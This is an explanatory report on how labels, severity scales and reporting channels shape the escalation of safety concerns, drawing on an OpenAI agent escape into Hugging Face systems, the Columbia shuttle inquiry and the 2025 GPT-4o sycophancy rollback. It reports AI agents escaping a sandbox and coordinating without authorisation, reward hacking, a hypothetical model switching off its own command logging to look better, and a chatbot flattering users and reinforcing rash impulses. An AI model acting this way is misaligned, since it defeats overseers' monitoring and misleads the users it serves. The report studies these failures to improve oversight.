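# How language and reporting channels affect the escalation of safety concerns inside AI companies

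## How a safety concern travels from the person who notices it to the person who decides

Escalation means passing a concern to someone who can make a decision about it because they have more authority or a wider view. At an AI company, the concern may be that a model deceives its testers, that a filter lets dangerous requests through, or that a customer seems to be planning violence. The person who notices the problem is seldom the person who can stop a test, delay a product or call the police. A reporting channel is any route the concern can take from one to the other, such as a conversation with a manager, a post in a chat thread, an anonymous line, a board committee or a government regulator.

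The escalation of safety concerns drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. In July, some AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the causes included weaknesses in how it had "responded to and escalated early warning signs". A team at OpenAI had seen some of those signs in late May.

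### Who sees what

Large AI developers employ roughly the same groups, though they divide the work differently. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers intended, and they call it misalignment when the model pursues something else. Much of their evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. Evaluators run tests, called evaluations, of what a model can do and how it behaves. They usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. Security engineers monitor machines and networks. They may see that an administrator's password was used at 3 a.m. but not know whether a person or a model used it.

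Policy enforcement staff read the conversations that automatic filters flag and decide whether to close a customer's account. Contractors, who often work for another firm, rate model answers in bulk and may notice early when a model's behavior changes, though they may have no access to the company's internal chat. Executives mostly see summaries, alongside release dates and costs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two further bodies near the top of the company. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of internal safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's safety and security practices.

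In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". All three had worked on safety at OpenAI, on subjects including alignment evaluations and chain-of-thought monitoring. They wrote the letter after OpenAI dismissed them. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and they said this was a pretext, KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their claim is plausible for the behaviour of models under test, but less so for what customers do with a finished product, which enforcement staff are better placed to see.

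### One concern, six steps

Suppose an evaluator is reading the transcripts of an overnight coding test. In one, the model got stuck on its task, turned off the program that records its commands, tried several things, turned the program back on, and submitted a correct answer. It had written in its chain of thought that a shorter record would look better. Nothing left the sandbox, no customer noticed anything, and the score was good.

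Someone or something first has to notice the problem, and here that depended on luck. Large tests produce more text than people can read, so companies rely on automatic monitors, which catch only what someone has set them to check. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors in 2026 but did not run them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Standard software monitoring practices do not help much either. *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues), a primer from Google's reliability engineers, advises setting alerts on what users experience and generally avoiding alerts on a system's internal behaviour. This is sound advice for a website, but a model that tampered with its own records while every service ran smoothly would not set off an alert based on user experience.

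The evaluator now has to describe what she found. If she calls it a "logging failure", which is accurate, the engineers who maintain the test machines will repair the program and close the ticket. If she calls it "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, the people who build the tests will adjust the scoring. A report of a "security incident" will go to a security engineer, who will look for an intruder and find none. If she writes "the model hid its actions from us", the report will probably reach the alignment researchers, who may ask whether training should stop. Each description is defensible. The danger is that she will choose the mildest or most familiar one, and so decide which experts investigate before anyone has discussed the matter.

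The person who notices a concern may tell her manager, post in a chat thread or page the on-call responder, the engineer who receives automatic alerts and makes the first decision about how to respond. Whoever receives the message first may lack the knowledge to judge it or the authority to act on it, or may assume that another team is handling it. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's on-call staff faced this kind of decision on 27 June 2026, when they traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board and judged that the evaluation did not need to stop.

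Some organisations have built a separate route for urgent news. In 1959, American agencies set up the CRITIC system to send warnings of urgent threats to the president and other top officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses CRITIC as a model in its proposals for a hypothetical AI project under the US government. According to a declassified CIA report cited in the paper, the time such intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one hour in the system's first year.

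At the fourth step, someone assigns a severity level, which determines how quickly people must be told of an event. Many software companies number these levels upwards from SEV0 or SEV1, the most severe. The level also determines who gets paged and whether leadership is told, as the software vendor Rootly explains in *What Are SEV Levels?*. *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained*, from another vendor, Splunk, describes severity as a measure of how acutely an event affects the business, and adds that no universal definition exists. On such a scale, the evaluator's discovery gets the lowest level because it has affected nobody, even though it matters because of what the model might do next time, when more is at stake.

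OpenAI found a similar gap after July. It wrote that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is therefore drawing up triggers based on what an agent does, such as trying to get round a boundary or coordinating with other agents without authorisation, even if it damages nothing.

How low to set such a threshold is open to argument. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require a pause, so that leaders have time to think. Crume and colleagues warn that alerts the responder cannot act on are noise, and a team that gets too many may stop reading them. The two positions are compatible if early reports go to a regular review and only urgent ones go to a pager.

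Pausing a test takes time and money, and it may be unclear who can order it. For example, the evaluator's manager may think that security has that power, while security thinks that the head of research does. OpenAI has promised to clarify these "decision rights", including who may approve a restart. It has also introduced a rule for the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. This rule does not cover misaligned behaviour that an employee detects, for which OpenAI made a looser commitment to ensure that staff triage and escalate it "appropriately".

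The last step is feedback to the person who raised the concern. In the invented case, the evaluator sees her ticket marked "resolved". She cannot tell whether the alignment team considered her finding and judged it harmless or never heard of it. Google's engineers write a review after each incident, without assigning blame, and share it widely. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as receive them. A representative would speak for dissenters so that they could stay anonymous.

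### The same word in different teams

Naming causes trouble partly because teams use the same words to mean different things. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a computer security definition of "incident" that includes potential jeopardy to a system and imminent threats that someone will violate a security policy. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, reserves "AI incident" for events that result in actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". An operations engineer tends to take "incident" to mean an outage. If the model in the invented case broke a security policy by switching off its records, a security engineer would call that an incident, someone who follows the OECD would call it a hazard, and the operations engineer may not count it as either.

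"Critical" is also ambiguous. On a severity scale, it describes something that has already gone badly wrong. When OpenAI wrote that its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", it was grading what a model could do in a cyberattack, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The company also uses "critical security boundary" for a barrier whose violation calls for an immediate page. An executive who reads "critical finding on Astra" in a subject line cannot tell which sense the sender meant.

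"Safety" has a broader meaning in some contexts than in others. OpenAI's technical report lists safety as one specialist team alongside alignment, security and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour). The word covers far more in the title of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Enforcement staff often use it to mean protecting users and the people around them. In everyday office language, "alignment" can also mean agreement between departments, as when a product manager asks for "alignment before launch".

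Specialists put up with this because their terms are precise. "Self-exfiltration", for example, means a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off the company's machines. "Escape" is vaguer because it also covers an agent that gets from its sandbox to the internet while its weights stay where they were. The two events call for different responses.

A precise term can still cover a wide range of behavior. OpenAI uses "reward hacking" for a boat in a racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course, and also for the cheating that was a main driver of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says most cases are simple shortcuts. Someone who has read a hundred reports of harmless reward hacking may well assume the next one is harmless too.

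In an online discussion of what employees of AI companies can say to the press, one commentator suggested another reason for technical wording: it lets employees say alarming things in a form that journalists find hard to turn into a damaging story, such as "self-exfiltration" instead of escaping the data centre. If so, jargon that makes a claim easier to voice should also make it easier to overlook, and an executive could miss the point as easily as a reporter. This is one person's opinion about dealing with the media, and applying it to messages inside a company is an inference.

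### Silence and psychological safety

Sometimes the evaluator says nothing. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems on a wide scale. They called this collective phenomenon organizational silence. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) uses the related term employee silence, which refers to an employee withholding a concern from people higher up.

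Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of their theory, traces the problem to managers' fear of bad news and to unstated beliefs, such as that top management knows best or that agreement is a sign of health. Employees come to think that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, often on little evidence. For example, a colleague dissents and then misses a promotion, and word spreads that the dissent was the reason. If managers ignore a few suggestions, people may conclude that they ignore them all, so the missing reply at the sixth step can also discourage people from raising the next concern. Top managers may then mistake the silence for consensus. The account is theoretical, though the paper cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

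Psychological safety is a narrower idea, which Edmondson (1999) defined in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* as a shared belief among team members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. The risk is looking foolish or disloyal, for example by admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. A friendly team may lack it, since close-knit groups can suppress disagreement, as Psych Safety notes in its summary of the same title. Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and found that psychological safety was associated with learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour once she accounted for psychological safety. These are associations within one company, and they concern behaviour inside a team, whereas an evaluator who feels safe among her colleagues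 may still think it useless to write to an executive.

### Three failures that look alike

When an escalation fails, outsiders nearly always see only that somebody knew and nothing happened. The message may never have arrived, because the evaluator kept quiet or because it stayed in a thread that nobody with authority read. The recipient may have read it without seeing why it mattered, or understood it well and chosen to carry on. A new reporting channel helps only when messages don't arrive. If recipients don't understand the warnings, the company needs plainer wording or a recipient who knows the field. If executives understand a warning and decline to act, the company has to change who decides or what influences the decision.

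In real cases, it is hard to tell whether a warning never arrived, was misunderstood, or was understood and declined. OpenAI wrote that the significance of what its team saw in May was "not apparent" to the leaders of the July response, which could mean that the message never reached them or that they did not understand it. The June alert certainly reached the on-call staff, but their decision alone doesn't show whether they misjudged the danger or accepted it. The clearest example of a declined warning is in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published by The Straits Times. Two employees e-mailed executives about security, and the executives answered that tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. Even there, the reply shows the executives' priorities, but we can only infer how well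 they understood the warning.

Four questions help to separate the possibilities in a given case: who noticed, what did they call it, whom did it reach, and who decided? Identifying who noticed narrows down what that person could have known. The second question can be answered only from the original wording, because people who look back on a disaster tend to describe the early signs in terms that nobody used at the time. The answer to the third should be a person or at least a role, so "the company knew" is not enough. The fourth may have no answer if everyone who saw the message believed that the decision belonged to somebody else.

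## The Columbia space shuttle, 2003: a communication failure with a full public inquiry

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 on its way back from a 16-day flight, and all seven astronauts died. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, saw the strike on film the next day. Several tried unsuccessfully to get pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit.

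The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, questioned the people involved and read their e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces many of these messages, so readers can see in unusual detail who noticed the danger, what they called it, whom they told and who decided. In its synopsis, which Spaceflight Now published, the Board called NASA's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

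### How foam strikes became "in-family"

The shuttle's designers regarded falling foam as dangerous. They specified that the tank must not shed debris that could endanger the crew, and they built the heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. As foam kept falling on later flights and the shuttles still landed safely, NASA staff came to see the damage as a "turnaround issue", meaning something to repair before the next flight.

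NASA classed a problem as "in-family" if staff had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood" it. "Out-of-family" described performance outside the expected range, or something that had never happened before. The definition of in-family had a loophole, because a result that broke the limits also counted if managers approved it. In practice, the term came to mean that the same thing had happened before and the crew had survived. The Board found that after two flights in 1993, NASA closed its files on foam damage partly because the debris was in-family, although nobody had worked out how to stop the foam from coming off.

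Two other labels caused similar trouble. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA had decided to tolerate, while "not a safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or the vehicle. In 1992, one NASA office classified a loss of foam as an accepted risk and another classified the same event as not a safety-of-flight issue. The Board concluded that managers had confused the two labels, even though an accepted risk can kill a crew.

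In October 2002, three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an "in-flight anomaly", which the agency would have had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it knew of from that spot this way. This time, managers instead assigned an "action", a task with a due date, and let the date slip until after Columbia's flight. Programme rules did not require anyone to discuss actions at Columbia's pre-launch review, and the Board found no discussion of this one in the review's documents.

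The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book about Challenger, the shuttle NASA lost in 1986. The Board used her term for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the seals in the booster rockets on several flights, and NASA took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were good enough. The physicist Richard Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so the erosion was a warning even when the crew came home. Vaughan's idea helps to explain how careful people can come to accept a danger through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. It also shows why dissent was hard, since by January 2003 an engineer who called foam a threat to the crew was contradicting a formal review that many of the managers had attended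 less than three months earlier.

### Three requests for pictures of the wing

The photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had caught a clear view of the impact. United Space Alliance, the contractor responsible for most shuttle operations, correctly classed the strike as out-of-family. Under the rules, this classification brought NASA and contractor engineers together to study the damage. The rules also required such a group to become a "Tiger Team", with set duties and answering to the shuttle programme's managers. It became the "Debris Assessment Team" instead, and the Board found that no mission manager took charge of it.

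The classification soon became less firm. According to a log entry on 20 January, the debris seemed similar in size to the piece that had hit Atlantis, although that piece had struck a booster and this one a wing. Two days later, a NASA safety official said that someone had told him the strike was in-family.

Military and intelligence agencies had cameras that might have photographed the wing in orbit. The Board counted three separate requests to use them.

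| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Agreed to explore it, and telephoned a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Telephoned a military support office and said that he was only gathering information |
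| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering department | Wrote the next day that the office in charge of the vehicle was not asking for outside images |

None of these requests followed the official route, which ran from the Mission Evaluation Room (the engineers supporting the flight) to the Mission Management Team and then to a flight dynamics officer. Rocha's team sent its request through the engineering department because mission managers had taken little part in the team's work and its members felt more comfortable with their own superiors. His e-mail warned that the damage might be anything from acceptable to "horrible", and asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. According to the Board, shuttle managers saw a request that came through engineering as something the engineers would like to have rather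 than something the flight needed.

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, learned on 22 January that Austin and Hale had contacted the military. The Board concluded that she probably then telephoned several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for the images, that none of them claimed one, and that she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request for images at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of making it, and told the military that it had found its own resources. Notes obtained by the investigators record different reasons: NASA could do nothing about any damage it saw, and the programme did not want to spend the resources.

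Ham, who led the mission management team, knew that somebody had asked for pictures, though she has said that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted them. Wald and Schwartz (2003) were therefore too generous when they wrote, in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, shortly before the Board published its findings, that she did not know about the three requests. The Board criticised managers for asking who wanted the photos instead of whether the photos were needed. It also noted that the same managers were relying on informal advice. Calvin Schomburg, a trusted expert on the shuttle's tiles, repeatedly told them that the damage would only mean repairs after landing. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, which the foam may have hit.

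### The "mandatory need" and the unsent e-mail

A manager at United Space Alliance told Pam Madera, Rocha's co-chair, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked the team's members what this meant, most of them shrugged, although it sounds like a fixed term, such as the standard phrases pilots use in an emergency. At the time, they had concluded that they could not demonstrate such a need. They would have had to show how bad the damage was, and they wanted the images to find that out.

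The Board saw this as a reversal of NASA's usual practice, since the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts reverses that burden of proof. The engineers also mistook Ham's refusal for a final answer to their own request, when she had been reacting at least partly to Hale's telephone call.

After the team's meeting on 22 January, Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and asked whether the engineers could speak to the head of their department before Friday's management meeting. He also mentioned the posters around NASA that told staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other members of the team said that people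 who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from peers and managers, a risk that psychological safety is supposed to remove.

It is hard to say what the e-mail would have achieved. Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered the next day to pursue the images through her own department's channels. Rocha declined because he thought the managers would refuse again without definitive data. Conte and a colleague took his concern to a flight director anyway. The flight director checked with another manager and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

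### The slide and the meeting of 24 January

The Debris Assessment Team based its analysis on Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's tiles. Engineers had tested the formula only with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The larger of Boeing's first two estimates of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board later put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, still 400 times the volume of the largest test piece.

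Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the formula ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile and had predicted too much damage in the tests. They called it "conservative" for that reason. It was conservative for small pieces of debris, but nobody had checked whether that held for a piece hundreds of times larger. The Boeing engineer who ran the numbers had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

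The team presented its findings to Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, at 7 a.m. on 24 January. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. One of Boeing's slides compared the test data with the actual debris. The business news site Bizcommunity points out that the slide's headline and first few sentences were reassuring and in large print, while the grounds for worry came further down. *Death by PowerPoint*, a blog post by McDreeamie Musings, observes that the most important information was in small type near the bottom, which is where the slide gave the caveat that the foam was far larger than anything in the tests.

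"Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times on the slide, with few or no numbers attached. Bizcommunity notes that the meaning shifts down the slide. The word first supports the claim that the formula was conservative, and later it appears among the reasons for doubt. A manager could take it to mean measurable, large or fatal. "640 times larger than the test pieces" in the headline would have been much harder to misread.

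An hour later, McCormack summarised the findings to the Mission Management Team without showing the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but he described Crater only as the official tool and did not say how far the foam was outside the range of its tests. He too spoke of "significant tile damage". Ham asked what he meant, and he said the shuttle could lose an entire tile. She asked whether this would be "a turnaround issue only", and he agreed. According to the Board, the official minutes did not mention the foam. A flight director had already e-mailed the crew that there was no concern, mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them.

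Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, is the slide's best-known critic. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, Tufte (2003) pointed readers to the page of the investigators' report that discusses the slide. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence*, he argues that the PowerPoint presentation hid how little the engineers knew and reassured NASA officials. A critic in Design Observer (2003) objected that Tufte, already known for his analysis of the Challenger charts, was again blaming bad information design.

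The order of events is another reason not to give the slide too much weight. Ham had cancelled the request for images two days before the engineers presented the slide, and her team did not see it at the meeting on 24 January. The slide may have influenced what McCormack chose to pass on, but that is an inference, and the engineers had stressed the uncertainties to him in person. He left out the size ratio when he reduced a long technical briefing to a few spoken sentences.

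Some engineers remained worried. Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at another NASA centre, asked a colleague on 28 January whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". He simulated landings with two flat tyres and found that the crew could survive such a landing, though it would be very serious. He sent his favourable results to a wide group but the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. The Board said it was disappointed by this, and by the fact that nobody involved told the Mission Management Team of their concerns.

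### Hindsight, schedule and authority

The warnings in these e-mails were less certain than they can seem in hindsight. The engineers concluded that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue. Rocha wrote this on 26 January, while complaining that Ham wrongly thought the analysis was finished. The next day, he and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed with the conclusion, although most of the engineers still wanted pictures. Ham did not have this analysis when she cancelled the request, but it would have supported her decision if she had reconsidered it.

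Furniss, who reported on Gehman's testimony to Congress for FlightGlobal, wrote that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. But Gehman told a Senate committee that "doing nothing is obviously the wrong answer," The Washington Times (2003) reported.

At the Board's request, NASA studied whether Atlantis could have rescued the astronauts, and judged the plan challenging but feasible. Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have survived until the 15th. The Board said this would have worked only if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, that the damage was potentially catastrophic. Ham cancelled the request on that seventh day. On that timetable, the five-day delay between Page's request and Hale's telephone call did at least as much harm as the cancellation.

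Considerable evidence supports the objection that schedule and authority mattered more than wording. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Ham was also helping to manage the next shuttle flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. The Board concluded that most of her questions about foam concerned that flight. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board found the workforce more convincing. But the Board wrote only that the launch date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers dealt with the foam strike.

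An exchange on 22 January supports the same objection. About an hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. Austin's answer that afternoon began with "NO". He explained that lost foam could cause damage that led to structural failure during re-entry, and he named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. The person in charge had therefore received a clear warning from a senior colleague. The Board observed that the key managers were asking the right question and admitting the danger, yet there was little follow-through and nobody revived the request for pictures.

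Plainer words would therefore probably not have been enough on 22 January. The labels had done more harm earlier, when managers called the Atlantis strike an "action" and so could keep flying while its cause remained unknown. The Board thought the launch schedule had probably influenced that choice too. But the labels also affected people who had no launch date to meet, such as the safety official who heard that the strike was in-family and did not try to get the images.

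## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' impressions against favourable metrics

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained at once that the chatbot now praised everything they wrote. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, The New York Times, 2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

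Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting raters' quirks instead of improving its answers. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions or rash plans can do real harm.

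The sycophancy came from a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

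### The evidence before the release

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the best ones, giving them to a small share of users while others kept the old version. Staff called the winning candidate HH. The table shows what the company knew about HH, according to OpenAI's second post and the Times investigation.

| Check | Result | Did it give a number? | Did it have a named category? | Could it block a release? |
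|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good | Yes | Yes, such as maths, coding and personality, but not sycophancy | OpenAI mentioned no such power |
| Safety evaluations | Among the highest-scoring candidates | Yes | Yes, mostly direct harm by malicious users | Yes |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | Yes | Yes, such as ratings, preferences and usage | OpenAI mentioned no such power |
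| Expert testers' "vibe checks" | Slightly off | No | Only loosely, as tone and style | Not by itself |

OpenAI also measured hallucination (a model making things up) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

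In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had received another warning, in puzzling e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into them. In this case the executives heard the concern first and needed a specialist to interpret it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether anyone connected these e-mails with the testers' remarks a month later. The investigations team might have found more such conversations, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody had yet asked it to look for psychological distress.

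### Did the testers call it sycophancy?

OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing of the update. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The Times gave a different impression. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the paper that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article mentions the channel before it describes the release decision.

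Both accounts could be true. The testers may have used the word "sycophancy" among themselves and written something milder to the decision-makers, or OpenAI may not have counted a chat channel as part of its testing. Employees may also have applied the word to the discussion only when they spoke to reporters months later, after it had become famous. The original messages would settle this, but they are not public.

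If the decision-makers read only that the model felt slightly off, they had little information to act on. But if they read that it was sycophantic, they overrode a specific warning about behaviour that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged. Neither account says who approved the release, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

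### Why the numbers won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and the testers' wording helps explain why. Staff can compare a score with last month's and argue about how large a drop they will accept, but they cannot do this with a comment that the model seems "slightly off". Nor does that comment suggest what to check next. If a tester had written "it praises bad ideas", a colleague could have tested the old and new versions on fifty bad business plans that afternoon. Like the NASA engineers who could not quantify the damage to Columbia's wing, the testers had to make their case without the evidence that would have supported it.

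The A/B test was also a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to like answers that flatter them. A sycophantic model should do well in such a test, so the good result could not show whether HH was more helpful or merely more flattering. The testers and the users may have been reacting to the same behaviour. OpenAI set the testers' doubts aside because users approved of the model, when it should have asked what users liked about it.

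The rollback suggests that a clearer name for the problem might still not have been enough. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. But Altman admitted publicly that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was probably less sycophantic than the version it replaced, since OpenAI called its responses "more balanced", and the company also adjusted the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. Even so, measured gains had again outweighed a fault that nobody had measured, although everyone involved now knew what it was called.

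The lack of a sycophancy evaluation is therefore a better explanation than the lack of a word for the problem. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. With a similar test, OpenAI could have measured what made the testers uneasy and compared the result with its other metrics. OpenAI was working on such a test in April 2025 but had not treated it as urgent.

Commercial pressure may help explain why. OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which they came back had become an important measure of success. A company that wants growth tends to build tools for measuring growth before it builds others. If that happened here, commercial pressure had already shaped the available evidence before anyone discussed HH.

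There is less evidence that executives knowingly put growth ahead of safety when they approved this update. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* states that management overrode the team's warning because engagement metrics took priority. Its source, the Times report, says that performance metrics prevailed over the warning but not what the decision-makers were thinking. A high return rate can mean both that people find a product useful and that it will make money, so the decision fits either motive. Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and linked it to a goal of 5 percent more daily users, but that was in October, six months later. Florida's attorney general alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing, but according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, that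 allegation concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024.

The decision may also have been an ordinary misjudgement. OpenAI called it "the wrong call", and had expected the update to be fairly subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. Discounting their unease was reasonable if they complained about every version, but it should have counted for much more if they seldom did. A company could find out how often such unease is justified by keeping a simple log of testers' impressions and what happened afterwards, and could then treat those impressions somewhat more like measurements.

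### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches because of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and to giving hands-on testing more weight in final decisions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

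OpenAI delivered the sycophancy test within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document that OpenAI published with the model, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users. These figures are a useful check from real conversations because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and a model can learn to score well under a particular method. The card's section on sycophancy does not give a score at which OpenAI would have withheld the model.

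It is harder to tell whether behaviour can now block a launch. In October 2025, OpenAI published new evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance, then added them to its standard pre-release checks. The next month it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which did slightly worse on both than the October version, though better than the August one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) discloses these declines, in keeping with the promise to publish limitations. Early measurements on real users suggested that the model did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

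Releasing the model was defensible. The declines were small, the test conversations were deliberately close to a worst case, and a company that blocked every update with one lower score would release very little. But OpenAI did not say how large a decline would have stopped the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model met a fixed threshold or someone judged it good enough. The addendum contains no sycophancy score and no impressions from expert testers. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the company's benchmarks test.

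Later releases followed a similar pattern. VentureBeat reported that the safety card for GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, showed declines in the sexual content and self-harm categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) records that by May the company was also testing its default chat model with simulated users in conversations about mental health. OpenAI has clearly extended what it measures, but these documents do not establish whether a tester who has only a bad feeling about a model carries more weight than in April 2025.

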